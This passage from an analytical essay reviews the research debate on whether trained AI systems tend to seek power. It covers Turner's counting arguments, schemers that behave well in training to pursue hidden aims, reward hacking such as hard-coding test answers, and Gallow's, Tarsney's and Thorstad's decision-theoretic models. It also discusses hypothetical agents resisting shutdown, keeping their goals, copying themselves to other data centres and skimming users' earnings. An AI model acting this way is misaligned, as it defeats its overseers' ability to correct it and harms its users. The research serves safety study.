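1. For most reward functions, the best policy tends to keep options open and avoid shutdown.
2. Developers use reward functions to train AI systems.
3. A well-trained system pursues whatever its reward function rewards.
4. Most well-trained systems would therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

Turner's 2022 argument shows that the third step fails. If designers reward a robot each time it puts a plate in the cupboard, the policy that earns the most reward is to take plates out and put them back for as long as possible, which gives a robot following it a reason to avoid the off switch. But if there were always plates on the table during training, a robot that had only learned to clear the table would have earned just as much. Once the table is clear, this robot has no reason to stay on. The reward function is the same in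 both cases, so we can't predict which robot training will produce by counting reward functions.

The third step also assumes that training gets close to the best policy, an assumption Richard Ngo had criticised in an earlier exchange with Turner. He said the best policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and finding it would take infinite computing power. By that standard, the best human would be born knowing practically everything, which doesn't help predict what actual people do. He also expected a fresh network trained on a random reward function to get stuck early and never form goals.

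Turner replied at the time that physicists begin with simplified models, such as spherical cows, and add details later. He argued that even an imperfect agent could usually find something better to do than let itself be shut down. Ngo answered that some simplified models describe a different phenomenon altogether. He suggested that networks might turn out to be good at learning rules of conduct and bad at learning to plan, in which case agents trained on almost any reward function could do well without seeking power.

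In a later note on this exchange, Turner wrote that Ngo had been "very right" and that failing to listen had been "a serious error" that made his work much less useful. Ngo's criticism about optimality is separate from the one about reward. Better training methods might partly answer Ngo's by bringing a robot closer to the best policy for some goal, but that goal could still be something other than reward.

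Turner kept the view that the theorems are informative about agents that plan by an internal goal, meaning a value that the agent itself gives to the outcomes it considers. If a robot compares plans by how many diamonds they lead to, it doesn't matter whether its trainers rewarded diamonds. The first step of the argument therefore still holds for such agents, with internal goals in place of reward functions. But concluding that *most* trained agents would seek power also requires knowing how often training produces each internal goal.

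This is partly why he preferred the 2022 paper with Tadepalli. He said that the 2021 paper made the mistake about reward "super strongly" and the sequel less strongly, because the sequel discussed learned policies and internal goals and he had edited it after noticing the problem. He thought the sequel had a chance of applying to realistic agents and was the better paper to show to machine-learning researchers, but he had been reluctant to publicise it because he feared it would encourage misguided worries about AI systems that maximise a single quantity. He added disclaimers about reward to the 2021 paper, but remained proud of it and thought it was well written within its scope.

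### "Irrelevant counting arguments"

By March 2024 Turner had become more critical of both papers. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because of the mistaken idea that AI systems are reward maximisers. In a footnote, he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and listed the two papers as his contributions.

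He mainly criticized the argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI system that behaves well during training only so that it can pursue its own aims later. The argument is that a system needs fairly specific goals to sincerely do what its trainers want, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still earn a high reward, so there are more possible schemers.

Turner answered with a parallel argument from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a network trained to add four-digit numbers using only 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so an astronomical number of functions get all 992 right. Almost all of them give wrong answers to most other problems. If counting these functions were a good guide, the network should have memorised the 992 answers and failed at everything else, but it learned to add. Turner concluded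 that counting provides roughly no evidence about what training will produce.

Evan Hubinger, who had made counting arguments about scheming himself, agreed that counting functions was invalid, as Turner reports in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. But Hubinger said he had always meant to count something else, such as the settings of a network's internal connections. Counting settings can give a very different answer from counting functions, because a million settings might produce one function and only a handful another. If training is more likely to find functions that many settings produce, the usual result could be a kind of function that is rare among all functions. Turner accepted that settings would be better to count, but said that nobody understands them well enough to do it.

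The addition example is good evidence against giving every possible goal the same weight, but not evidence that power-seeking goals are rare. Training evidently produces correct addition much more easily than we would expect from a count of the possibilities, but we can't tell from this whether it also produces short-sighted or task-bound goals more easily than far-sighted ones.

Turner similarly limited his conclusion to language models trained mainly to predict text and then lightly trained on human feedback. He explicitly excluded systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously. When a reader asked about very long training on tasks that reward outcomes, he replied that this could be a very bad idea, since it might well produce agents with broad goals, but he still didn't think it would lead to disaster by default.

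This leaves a large exception, because the power-seeking argument has always been mainly about capable agents. Another reader already doubted that "light" described the training of GPT-4 and Claude 3, which probably included a good deal of reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. Turner worried about people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects, about competitive pressure to automate decisions, and about misuse by governments. By September 2024 he was less pessimistic about the technical problem of controlling advanced AI, and thought most of the remaining risk came from misuse.

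### Did he withdraw too much?

The writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question another reader posted in response to the dispute. Turner had limited his 2022 argument to policy-gradient methods and accepted that some theoretical agents do maximise reward.

The disagreement is clearest over AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by combining a network that estimates how good a position is with a search through possible continuations. One commenter on Turner's 2024 essay argued that more search corrects the network's mistakes, bringing the whole system closer to choosing whatever earns the most reward. Programs of this kind will give up pieces or territory to make a win more certain, because only winning earns a reward. Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's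 skill comes from what the network has learned, since it plays extremely well even without the search.

AlphaZero is a special case because its search can use the rules of the game to determine exactly when it has won, and few useful jobs have such rules. But if developers built a household robot that searched through plans and scored them with the same function used to train it, the third step of the original argument would be roughly true of that robot.

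A different objection is that a simple training algorithm can produce a network that learns and plans on its own. This is possible, and it would make the theorems about planning agents more relevant. But such a network might plan to get something that accompanied reward in training, rather than reward itself.

In 2025 Turner returned to the subject because language models had begun to cheat on their tasks, for example by writing the expected test answers into their code instead of solving the problem. People called this "reward hacking" and asked whether it proved him wrong. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he distinguished passing a task in an unintended way from wanting the reward signal for its own sake, and said almost all known cases were of the first kind. The AI company Anthropic had tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards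 rewriting its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

That result is fairly good evidence about tampering. But a model could also have reward as its goal and pursue it by doing its tasks, and Turner acknowledged that nobody has a reliable test for this, because different motives can produce the same behaviour.

He also took back part of his 2022 reasoning. He had argued that a system can't come to care about reward early in training because it doesn't yet know what reward is. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that crave it, before reinforcement learning begins. He now considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously. He said he would be proved wrong if, for example, a system chose reward without finishing the task over finishing the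 task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time.

The distinction between wanting tests to pass and wanting reward matters for the power-seeking argument. A system that wants its tests to pass has no further use for power once they pass, but one that wants as much reward as possible, for as long as possible, has a reason to keep control of the source. Some readers of *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* doubted that the distinction matters much for safety. One thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 really want to "solve the task", but in a sense closer to what earned reward than to what people intended. Another pointed out that there will presumably be no reward signal to seize once a model is in use, though a third thought models might keep learning from rewards after release.

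### Power-seeking as a learned habit

In late 2024 Turner proposed another route to power-seeking. People will train AI agents to complete tasks reliably and without help, and many of those tasks involve gaining some form of power, such as money, computing resources or access to other systems. Agents that gain power will tend to succeed, so training will repeatedly reinforce gaining it. Eventually an agent may seek power for its own sake, even when its user has no need for it. Ngo and colleagues had briefly suggested something similar in 2022.

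Turner compared this to flattery in chatbots. People reward answers they like, and flattery makes answers on many subjects more likeable, so the chatbot learns to flatter people in general. An agent might similarly learn to reserve more computers than it needs, or skim a little of its user's earnings into its own account. More dangerously, it might copy itself to another data centre "just in case" something happens to the original. These are invented examples, and Turner didn't report an experiment.

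This argument depends on how often the training tasks reward gaining power, not on a claim about most goals. Developers can estimate that frequency by looking at the tasks. Suppose an agent trains on 100 kinds of task, ten times each, and extra computers help with 60 of them. If the agent gets the computers whenever they help and always succeeds, training reinforces getting computers 600 times but reinforces finishing any particular kind of task only ten times.

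Each of those tasks could be capped, short and narrow. Limiting the goals that developers assign therefore protects less here than it does against the power-seeking that the usual argument predicts. Getting power has become one of the agent's goals, so the agent doesn't have to work out that power would help with its assigned goal.

The same example also shows a weakness in Turner's argument. In all 1,000 cases, training also reinforces doing what the user asked, so the agent might learn to get computers when the user's task requires them and otherwise leave them alone. The argument holds only if training at least sometimes produces the cruder habit of getting computers regardless of the task. Turner called the conclusion likely in one version of the argument, but claimed only "a decent chance" in another.

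Gwern objected that he couldn't see how this differed from ordinary instrumental convergence. He argued that a good agent that has to handle varied, unpredictable jobs should keep some savings and buy a little spare computing power, just as people buy insurance. He added that any desire must ultimately consist of parts that simply act, and that nobody would say a muscle wants to twitch for its own sake. Another reader paraphrased Turner's reply as saying that the agent as a whole would want power, with no larger plan behind it.

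The two explanations make different predictions in some situations. Suppose an agent has finished its work, expects no more, and could get a computer it will never use by doing a minute of paperwork. An agent that values computers only as a means should refuse, but one that has learned to value them for their own sake might accept. Turner's own predictions were less specific. He expected agents to be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and to seek power in unfamiliar situations without any larger plan. Gwern thought both predictions were already true of language models. If so, they are poor tests of the new idea.

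Developers would also struggle to train the habit away by the usual means. An agent that gets extra computers for the user can take the same actions and produce the same results as one that gets them for itself, so feedback on actions or results reinforces both. Turner suggested basing the feedback partly on activity inside the network, where the two motives might look different.

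## 2024 to 2026: philosophers test the claim with unknown goals

Turner came to think that predictions about AI systems depend on what training does to a network. Meanwhile, several philosophers took up the older question of how much we can predict about a rational agent if we know nothing about its goals. If rationality alone made most agents seek power, we could predict power-seeking without knowing the effects of training.

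These philosophers mostly assume that the agent picks the act with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow spreads probability over the numbers that Sia, his imagined superintelligence, might give to each way the world could turn out (a "world", for short). He does so under three conditions:

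- We don't expect any world to satisfy her better than any other.
- She is as likely to value a world a certain amount above that common average as the same amount below it.
- Learning how much she values some worlds tells us nothing about how much she values the rest.

From this he proves that in a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is watering a plant.

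When Sia has at least three acts to choose from, she is more likely to choose some than others. If her values for all worlds follow the same bell curve, she tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over several worlds, and averages are less often extreme than single values, so such an act is less often the best or the worst option. For example, if two acts have certain results and a third leads to one of two other worlds depending on a coin toss, the third is best about 30 per cent of the time and the other two about 35 per cent each.

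Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can keep them and choose between tea and coffee later, or accept new desires that will make her choose tea. She could end up with tea and her old desires, coffee and her old desires, or tea and new desires. If the values she assigns to these three outcomes all come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the one she values most, so she keeps her desires two thirds of the time.

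Finally, Sia tends to make choices that allow her more choices later. In one of Gallow's games, she can take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. If there are five prizes, the first is her favourite only one time in five, so there is an 80 per cent chance that she waits.

### Planning ahead or choosing step by step

Gallow finds this last tendency in two kinds of planner. A "resolute" agent compares complete plans at the start and sticks to the best one, even if a later step no longer looks worthwhile. A "sophisticated" agent chooses one step at a time and predicts what she will want later, so she doesn't rely on a plan she would abandon. In the prize game, a resolute Sia will probably wait, because four of the five plans begin with waiting. A sophisticated Sia will probably wait too, because she compares the first prize with the best of the other four.

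In other situations they behave very differently. Suppose someone who can predict Sia perfectly gave her 100 paperclips yesterday if and only if she will hand one back tomorrow. She will learn the prediction before then unless she gives up 90 paperclips today. Once she knows whether she has the 100, handing one back only loses her a paperclip. If she doesn't know, handing one back is strong evidence that she has the 100, and on the decision theory Gallow uses for this example, she acts on such evidence.

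The resolute Sia plans to hand back one paperclip, does so even though she knows the prediction, and ends up with 99. The sophisticated Sia doesn't trust herself to hand one back if she knows the prediction, so she gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning it. She then hands one back and ends up with 9. An agent that can commit itself to a plan behaves like the resolute Sia, and software that can edit itself might well have that ability.

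### Why these tendencies fall short of seizing resources

The tendencies Gallow describes make some acts more likely than others, but those acts may still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either.

He also doubts that the tendencies favour acquiring resources or intelligence. Sia can't foresee what she would choose after making herself smarter, so becoming smarter may leave more to chance. A plan to exterminate humanity depends on how people fight back, which is hard to predict. A future without people might also give her fewer choices, because other agents keep forcing her to make decisions.

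Wanting more choices also doesn't mean wanting to survive. In another of his games, Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most plans in this game begin with roulette, so the resolute Sia will probably play. The sophisticated Sia probably will too, though she is more likely than the resolute one to take the safe option.

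The game is a fair counterexample to treating the two as the same, but an unusual one, because the safe option also takes away all her later choices. Ordinarily, an agent that stays alive has more choices than one that doesn't.

Gallow thinks the desire to keep one's desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. It could lead Sia to resist people who want to shut her down and change her. But people may also help her satisfy her desires, and whether they are mainly a help or a threat depends on what those desires are.

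### Do similar worlds have similar values?

Gallow's third condition drew the most direct objection when he posted a draft on LessWrong. Some readers thought it unnatural, because an agent that values one world highly will probably also value a nearly identical world. Gallow told another critic that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could find, as a charitable reading of Bostrom's thesis. He said that anyone who objected to it should explain which distribution to use instead.

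One reader expected a different result in a setting where a thousand numbers describe the state of the world, Sia changes them over a million steps, and better technology lets her make larger changes. He predicted that most randomly chosen goals would make her improve her technology first. Gallow said he had no idea how it would turn out.

The same reader argued that comparing complete plans two at a time misses the point, because any two plans can be equally likely to beat each other even if the best plan nearly always starts by improving technology. This is right, and Gallow's own prize game is an example. Taking today's prize is as likely as any other plan to win a comparison of two, but four fifths of the time the best plan begins with waiting.

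A small example shows how much depends on the third condition. Suppose Sia can tidy a garden by hand, which can lead to three nearly identical futures, or with a bulldozer, which can lead to three very different ones. If the values of all six futures are independent, each future is equally likely to be the best, so she uses the bulldozer half the time. If the three futures from working by hand have nearly the same value, she is in effect comparing one random value with the highest of three, so she uses the bulldozer 75 per cent of the time. Power lets an agent choose among very different futures, and Gallow's condition therefore leaves out one of the main reasons for wanting it.

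His request for a better distribution is still fair. Two futures are similar for Sia only if they are similar in the ways she cares about. If she cares only about the order of the flowerpots, the three gardens she could tidy by hand may differ greatly, while the three she could flatten may not differ at all. She would then work by hand 75 per cent of the time. So the objection shows that Gallow's distribution can understate the appeal of power, but replacing it requires an assumption about Sia's goals.

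### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney assumes less about the goal distribution. His three conditions don't require the values of different outcomes to be independent, but they require the distribution to treat all outcomes alike, which still means that no two can be more similar than any other two.

He defines power by the probabilities an agent can bring about. Suppose an agent's choices affect whether a wall ends up red, blue or green. It has more power if it can produce a wider range of probabilities for the three colours, and Tarsney makes "wider" precise in four ways:

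- **Inclusion.** The stronger position offers everything the weaker one does, and more. For example, one room contains red and blue paint, and another contains red, blue and green. The second room is better if green is the agent's favourite and equally good otherwise. If the agent settles ties by tossing a coin, it chooses the second room two thirds of the time.
- **Interiority.** The stronger position allows improvement in every direction. One machine paints the wall each colour with a probability of 1/3, and another has a lever that can raise any colour's probability to 1/2. Every agent with any preference between the colours chooses the lever.
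- **Permuted inclusion.** The stronger position offers everything the weaker one does, and more, once we swap some outcomes around. Suppose the first machine gives red 1/2, blue 1/3 and green 1/6. The second lets the agent choose between giving them 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and giving them 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second offers more after we swap red and blue. But agents that prefer red choose the first machine and agents that prefer blue choose the second, so each is equally likely.
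- **Permuted interiority.** The stronger position allows improvement in every direction once we swap some outcomes around. Suppose the first machine gives red 60 per cent and the others 20 each. The second gives blue 60 and the others 20 each, and lets the agent move ten points from any colour to any other. Agents that prefer blue to red choose the second machine. So do some that slightly prefer red but hate green, because they can halve green's chances.

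Under every distribution that meets Tarsney's conditions, a random agent is more likely than not to choose greater power in the senses of inclusion and permuted interiority. It chooses greater power in the sense of interiority with probability 1, and would accept a small risk to get it. For permuted inclusion, he can show only that the agent is at least as likely to choose greater power as less.

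These results support some familiar claims about survival and information. An agent that survives can usually still bring about whatever would have followed its destruction, because it can choose to do nothing. Free information can't reduce an agent's power, because the agent can ignore it.

But Tarsney admits that most real choices close off some possibilities, so an agent will rarely face options that inclusion or interiority can rank. Interiority also never applies if the weaker position already lets the agent guarantee some outcome, because a probability of 1 can't be increased. An agent with an easy capped goal may already have such a guarantee.

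Gallow finds less support for power partly because he counts worlds differently. In most of his results, a world's description includes how Sia got there, so a red wall painted from the first room and a red wall painted from the second are different worlds. This also means the agent might refuse the lever because it dislikes pulling levers. The agent choosing between two colours and three now has five worlds to compare, and if all the values come from the same distribution, it chooses the larger room 60 per cent of the time instead of 67.

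Tarsney agrees that an agent with preferences about its own acts, such as an aversion to seeking power, would not necessarily choose power. He suspects that his weaker results would still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent should think it no more likely to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it. That assumption is reasonable for an agent with unknown goals, but it would be odd for a system whose developers had spent months training it not to seek power.

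### Two agents that want different powers

It is natural to look for a single measure that ranks every position by power and predicts what random agents will choose. Tarsney proves that no such measure exists under his conditions. With four possible outcomes, the proof compares two options:

- Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each.
- Option B lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, and the other three then have 1/6 each.

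Suppose an agent dislikes only one outcome, valuing it at 0 and the others at 1. With option A, it rules that outcome out and scores 1. With option B, it scores 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6, or 5/6, so it picks A. An agent that likes only one outcome scores 1/3 with A and 1/2 with B, so it picks B.

We can build one goal distribution in which almost every agent dislikes a single outcome, and another in which almost every agent likes a single outcome. Both can meet all of Tarsney's conditions, because the outcome each agent likes or dislikes is random. Nearly every agent picks A under the first distribution and B under the second, so an ignorant observer can't tell which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

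Tarsney considers a tempting measure of power, the highest probability an agent can give to an event (any set of outcomes), averaged over all events. A and B give the same power by this measure. An agent that likes two outcomes and dislikes the other two would be indifferent between A and B, since it scores 2/3 either way. In general, A is better for an agent when its two middle-ranked outcomes are worth more to it in total than its best and worst outcomes.

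The example matters for bounded goals because a capped goal can be of either type. If nearly any outcome meets the cap, the agent mainly wants to avoid the few that don't. If hardly any outcome meets it, as with curing a disease, the agent wants to concentrate its efforts on those few. Both agents want power, but the first might need only basic security, while the second might need research facilities such as a laboratory.

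### The exception for near-absolute power

The gaps in Tarsney's rankings matter much less if future AI systems have a good chance of near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no position can be better for an agent that maximises expected value. Tarsney points out that near-absolute power must be nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available probabilities changes expected value only slightly.

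He makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power has serious drawbacks. Both exceptions matter in the four-outcome example. Suppose option C lets the agent choose one outcome to have a 97 per cent probability, with 1 per cent for each of the others. The agent that likes only one outcome scores 0.97, far above the 1/2 it gets from B. But the agent that dislikes only one scores 0.99, slightly below the 1 it gets from A, so it would turn down near-absolute power even if getting it took no effort.

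The agents differ even more if they have to take risks to get power. Suppose an attempt to gain absolute power sometimes fails, and failure leads to an outcome of value 0. The agent that likes only one outcome should prefer the attempt to option B as long as the chance of failure is below 50 per cent. The agent that dislikes only one outcome should not accept any risk if it can have option A.

Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little about AI systems from instrumental convergence in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and seeking power often means giving up a quiet life. Power as he defines it also doesn't have to come at anyone else's expense. He imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that if any one of them suggested toppings, the others would accept, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they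 want different things and won't give way.

### Thorstad's harmless region

In both the 2024 and 2026 versions of his paper, Thorstad attacks counting goals. He imagines that developers replace an AI's single shutdown state with a large set of states called Dreamland. The AI can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland, and each state is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep.

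The far-sighted robot can shut down or stay in one of three rooms. Suppose its designers replace shutdown with a Dreamland of 97 states, giving it 100 states in which it could remain. If we reshuffle its values over those states, the highest value falls in Dreamland 97 per cent of the time. The argument that most goals favour staying on now implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland.

Thorstad offers defenders of the counting argument two ways to respond. They can accept the result, but then developers can remove the threat just by building a Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. If it gives them all the same value, Dreamland counts as one state again, and the robot's chance of choosing it falls from 97 per cent to 25. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but notes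 that it abandons the counting. The fall comes from a judgement about what the agent cares about.

Turner replied earlier that a program's design limits which states it can distinguish. That reply doesn't help much here, because the AI can tell Dreamland's states apart and choose among them.

A better reply is that people usually give robots goals about the world outside Dreamland. A robot whose goal is a clean kitchen gives every state in Dreamland the value 0 and has no reason to go there while the kitchen is dirty. This makes Dreamland a poor safety measure for most systems people would want to build. But the reply depends on knowing what goals robots have, so it doesn't defend the counting argument.

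### Goals that an agent could easily have had

Thorstad uses his own values to support his doubts about reshuffled goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him someone who thinks robbery mildly good and helping terrible, but it is not plausible that he could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of reshuffling his values favour some crime, but that does not make him any more likely to commit one.

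He thinks the same is true of a superintelligence that would rather shut down than harm people. He argues that even with imperfect training data and an imperfect ability to learn morality, such a system would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. In the 2024 version, he objected that the theorems ignore the people who design AI systems, and so show at most that designers should use some judgement.

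A defender might answer that training sometimes does swap one goal for another, as it did with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level. Some swaps are therefore easy, and the worrying ones are those that training doesn't penalize.

This answers the suggestion that AI systems could hardly have had different goals, but it also accepts Thorstad's main point that we shouldn't count all swaps equally, because some are easy and others are practically impossible.

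His optimism about moral learning needs more support than his attack on counting does. In 2024 he distinguished moral understanding from moral motivation. He cited evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, but he said only that pessimists had to argue their case on motivation. Pessimists could fairly ask the same of him. Most robbers know that robbery is wrong, and a system might also know this and still have a goal that favours robbery.

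### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's argument needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that it is hard to define "promotes" so that this premise holds.

The usual idea is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires an alternative to compare the action with. Comparing it with doing nothing fails when doing nothing is the best strategy. If a job applicant is certain to get the job unless he pesters the department, doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, even though it can't raise his chances above those of doing nothing.

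Comparing the chance of reaching a goal after an action with the chance just before it also fails. Suppose an academic is 95 per cent likely to get tenure if he publishes regularly, 75 per cent if he publishes occasionally and 0.1 per cent if he never publishes. He will very probably publish regularly, so his chance beforehand is about 91 per cent. Publishing occasionally would lower it to 75 per cent, so by this standard it works against getting tenure, which Sharadin finds absurd.

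His solution is to always name the alternative. Publishing occasionally promotes getting tenure if the alternative is never publishing, but not if the alternative is publishing regularly. On this view, the claim that acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete until we specify what the agent would do instead. Buying a second oven promotes baking a cake if the alternative is to sit and wait, but it may hinder baking if the alternative is to start right away.

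Sharadin concludes that the probabilistic account of promotion doesn't support Bostrom's premise, and neither do accounts that define promotion by how well an action fits a goal. In a companion paper, he argues that even if agents do have such reasons to acquire resources, the reasons are probably very weak.

The objection works against a slogan such as "resources help with any goal", but it is weaker against the theorems, which already specify the alternatives. Turner and colleagues compare staying on with shutting down, and Tarsney compares one set of available probabilities with another. The objection is also compatible with a narrower premise, such as that acquiring resources promotes most goals better than sitting idle does. That premise is plausible, but a capable agent will usually have better options than sitting idle.

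### Doing without a goal distribution

In *The Veto Variable* (August 2026), Aaron Kingsley Clark tries to avoid the problems with the distribution of goals by starting from the fact that people can override an AI. Suppose the AI treats its goal as settled, doesn't expect an override to correct any mistake, and would achieve less if people stopped it. The chance of an override then lowers its expected success, so anything that reduces that chance has some value to the AI. This holds for every goal that meets these conditions, so Clark doesn't need to say how common any goal is.

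He concedes, in reply to Gallow, that the argument gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict behaviour. For example, an AI that has a 1 per cent chance of being stopped by people shouldn't take a 5 per cent risk of losing everything to prevent that.

The conditions also exclude many bounded goals, such as a task the AI has already finished or a myopic goal that nobody could interrupt in time. Clark accepts that an AI unsure of its own goal may want people to be able to correct it. He also says it is contested how common AI systems with settled goals are, so even this argument eventually depends on facts about the goals that AI systems have.

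### What the philosophers need from training

A few predictions hold even when we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. An agent will improve its ability to bring about whatever it likes if it gives up nothing by doing so. It will probably keep its desires if nothing else is at stake. It will find near-absolute power very attractive if it expects to get little of what it wants otherwise. In other cases, the prediction depends on which probability distribution over goals we assume, and rationality alone doesn't determine which distribution is right.

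This shouldn't reassure anyone very much. Tarsney says that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He would most like to know how often such an agent would seek power when it had only a limited chance of success and a lot to lose. He says the challenge is to find a well-motivated distribution for the calculation.

One reader of Gallow's draft on LessWrong argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one real training produces. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on which desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

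We would learn more from even rough facts of this kind than from another theorem about unknown goals. In the four-outcome example, if training gave 80 per cent of agents a single outcome to avoid and 20 per cent a single outcome to reach, we could predict that 80 per cent would choose option A. If those proportions were reversed, 80 per cent would choose B.

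## 2021 to 2026: whether training confines an AI's goals to its task

Gallow called for evidence about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and one place to look is how they are trained. Training usually scores a system only on its task. Critics of the power-seeking argument think this should produce myopic or task-bound goals, which don't extend beyond the task.

### What an episode can reward

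An episode is the stretch of activity over which a training process scores a system and updates it. In one episode, an AI system might have an hour to repair a faulty program. It reads the error messages, perhaps rents an extra server, changes some code and runs the tests. It scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training then makes the system more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring episodes and less likely to repeat what it did in low-scoring ones.

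The system gets one score for everything it did in the hour, so a single success also strengthens actions that contributed nothing. Over many episodes, these accidental effects cancel out. Suppose the system rents the server in half of its episodes and passes 60 per cent of the time with it and 50 per cent without it. The average score is 0.55. Episodes with the server average 0.05 above that and the others 0.05 below, so training gradually makes renting more common. If the server made no difference to the pass rate, training would on average make renting neither more nor less common.

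Now suppose the system sometimes leaves the server running at the end of the hour, which would help it next week. The episode's score is fixed before then, so keeping the server earns as much as cancelling it, and training reinforces neither choice.

Preparing for next week can even lower the system's score. If developers subtract 0.01 for every minute the system takes, and arranging a long lease takes two minutes, each lease lowers its score by 0.02, and training will tend to remove the habit. The best reason to expect narrow goals is that a system that acts on long-term goals during training wastes effort that a system concerned only with the episode would put into the task.

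But training penalises a system for spending the two minutes, not for wanting a server next week. A system that wants the server but does nothing about it during the hour loses no score. Training that creates no pressure towards long-term goals therefore does not necessarily create pressure against them.

It also isn't always obvious where an episode ends. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes the intuitive episode, which is the unit of work developers have in mind, from the incentivized episode, which is the period over which training pushes a system to get results. Suppose developers score a system at the end of each day, but also run ten copies for a week and keep only the copy with the best total. A copy that spends Monday afternoon building tools for the rest of the week is more likely to be kept, so the incentivized episode is a week long even though the developers have a day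 in mind.

A score can also depend on effects the grader expects after the episode ends. If a manager grades an AI's business plan by the profit she expects over five years, training favours plans that look good over that period, even though the episode ends when she gives the grade and the actual profits don't affect training.

All this leaves three questions about any trained system, and the arguments in this dispute often answer one of them as if it were another:

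- What does training select for? In the example, it selects for passing the tests within the hour.
- What does the system represent as its aim, if it has one? It might be passing the tests, writing software that works, or pleasing whoever runs the tests.
- How does that aim extend to new situations? A system that aims at working software might or might not want to go on improving the program after the hour is up.

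How episodes assign credit tells us a lot about selection, but much less about the aim or its reach.

### What longer tasks select for

Richard Ngo, whose criticism of the 2021 theorems Turner later accepted, had already moved the argument towards training in *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* (2021). He objected that Bostrom's thesis concerns goals an AI could have, rather than goals likely to arise in systems people build. In the comments, he borrowed a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Perhaps almost all possible ways of putting a car together leave out the steering wheel, but we learn very little about actual cars from this, because carmakers choose only a small part of the possible designs.

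This is a good objection to counting possible goals, but Ngo didn't find it reassuring. He predicted that agents trained on difficult enough objectives in rich enough environments would come to value survival, resources, knowledge and power for their own sake. Training would instil these goals because agents that had them performed better, much as evolution gave people similar goals. The agents wouldn't have to work out that these things are useful. Turner made a related argument in 2024 about learned habits of gaining power.

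Ngo attached conditions to the prediction. Training environments differ from the real world, so an agent that could never improve itself in training wouldn't acquire self-improvement as a final goal, although it might later work out that improving itself was useful. Training also makes small changes to what the agent already does, so it is unlikely to produce anything as intricate as tampering with the reward. Influence also has to be useful within the time over which the agent acts. Ngo expected that environments complex enough to produce general intelligence would meet this condition.

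Suppose setting up an extra server takes three hours, after which the work goes one and a half times as fast. In a two-hour task, the server would not be ready in time to help. In a 16-hour task, the 13 hours left after setup are worth 19.5 hours of ordinary work, so getting the server is better. At nine hours, both plans get the same amount of work done. Training on tasks longer than that would reward acquiring the server, even if the system never came to care about anything beyond the episode.

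Grace doubts there is much economic incentive to train AI systems for very long-term goals, because people plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years. That is probably right about goals that span centuries. However, the server example shows that resources can become worth acquiring within a day and a half of office hours, and many companies would pay for an AI that could run a project for a year.

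The tasks AI systems can complete have become much longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a system succeeds half the time. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited a METR estimate of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

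These figures don't measure the length of training episodes, since a system might do in 20 minutes what takes a person two days, or learn on short tasks and then cope with longer ones. A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for a lot of paid work. But developers who want an AI to do two days' work have an obvious reason to train it on tasks of that size. Ngo and colleagues say that training an AI directly on tasks such as original scientific research or running large organisations could give it broad goals.

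Ngo points out that an agent trained only on a very simple task will never acquire complex skills, which limits how far developers can avoid the problem by narrowing the task when they train a system from scratch. He also describes a way around this limit, in which a first stage of training on a large amount of text makes the system capable and a second stage shapes its goals. Modern language models are trained in roughly this way, so a very capable system could have had its goals shaped mostly on short tasks. Whether the first stage also instills goals is an open question.

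Training can continue while an AI is in use. One reader of Ngo's post gave the example of KataGo, a strong Go program. If developers keep updating an AI on its real work, training can select partly for the results of that work, and a long-running customer account could become one very long training episode.

### The dispute about counting

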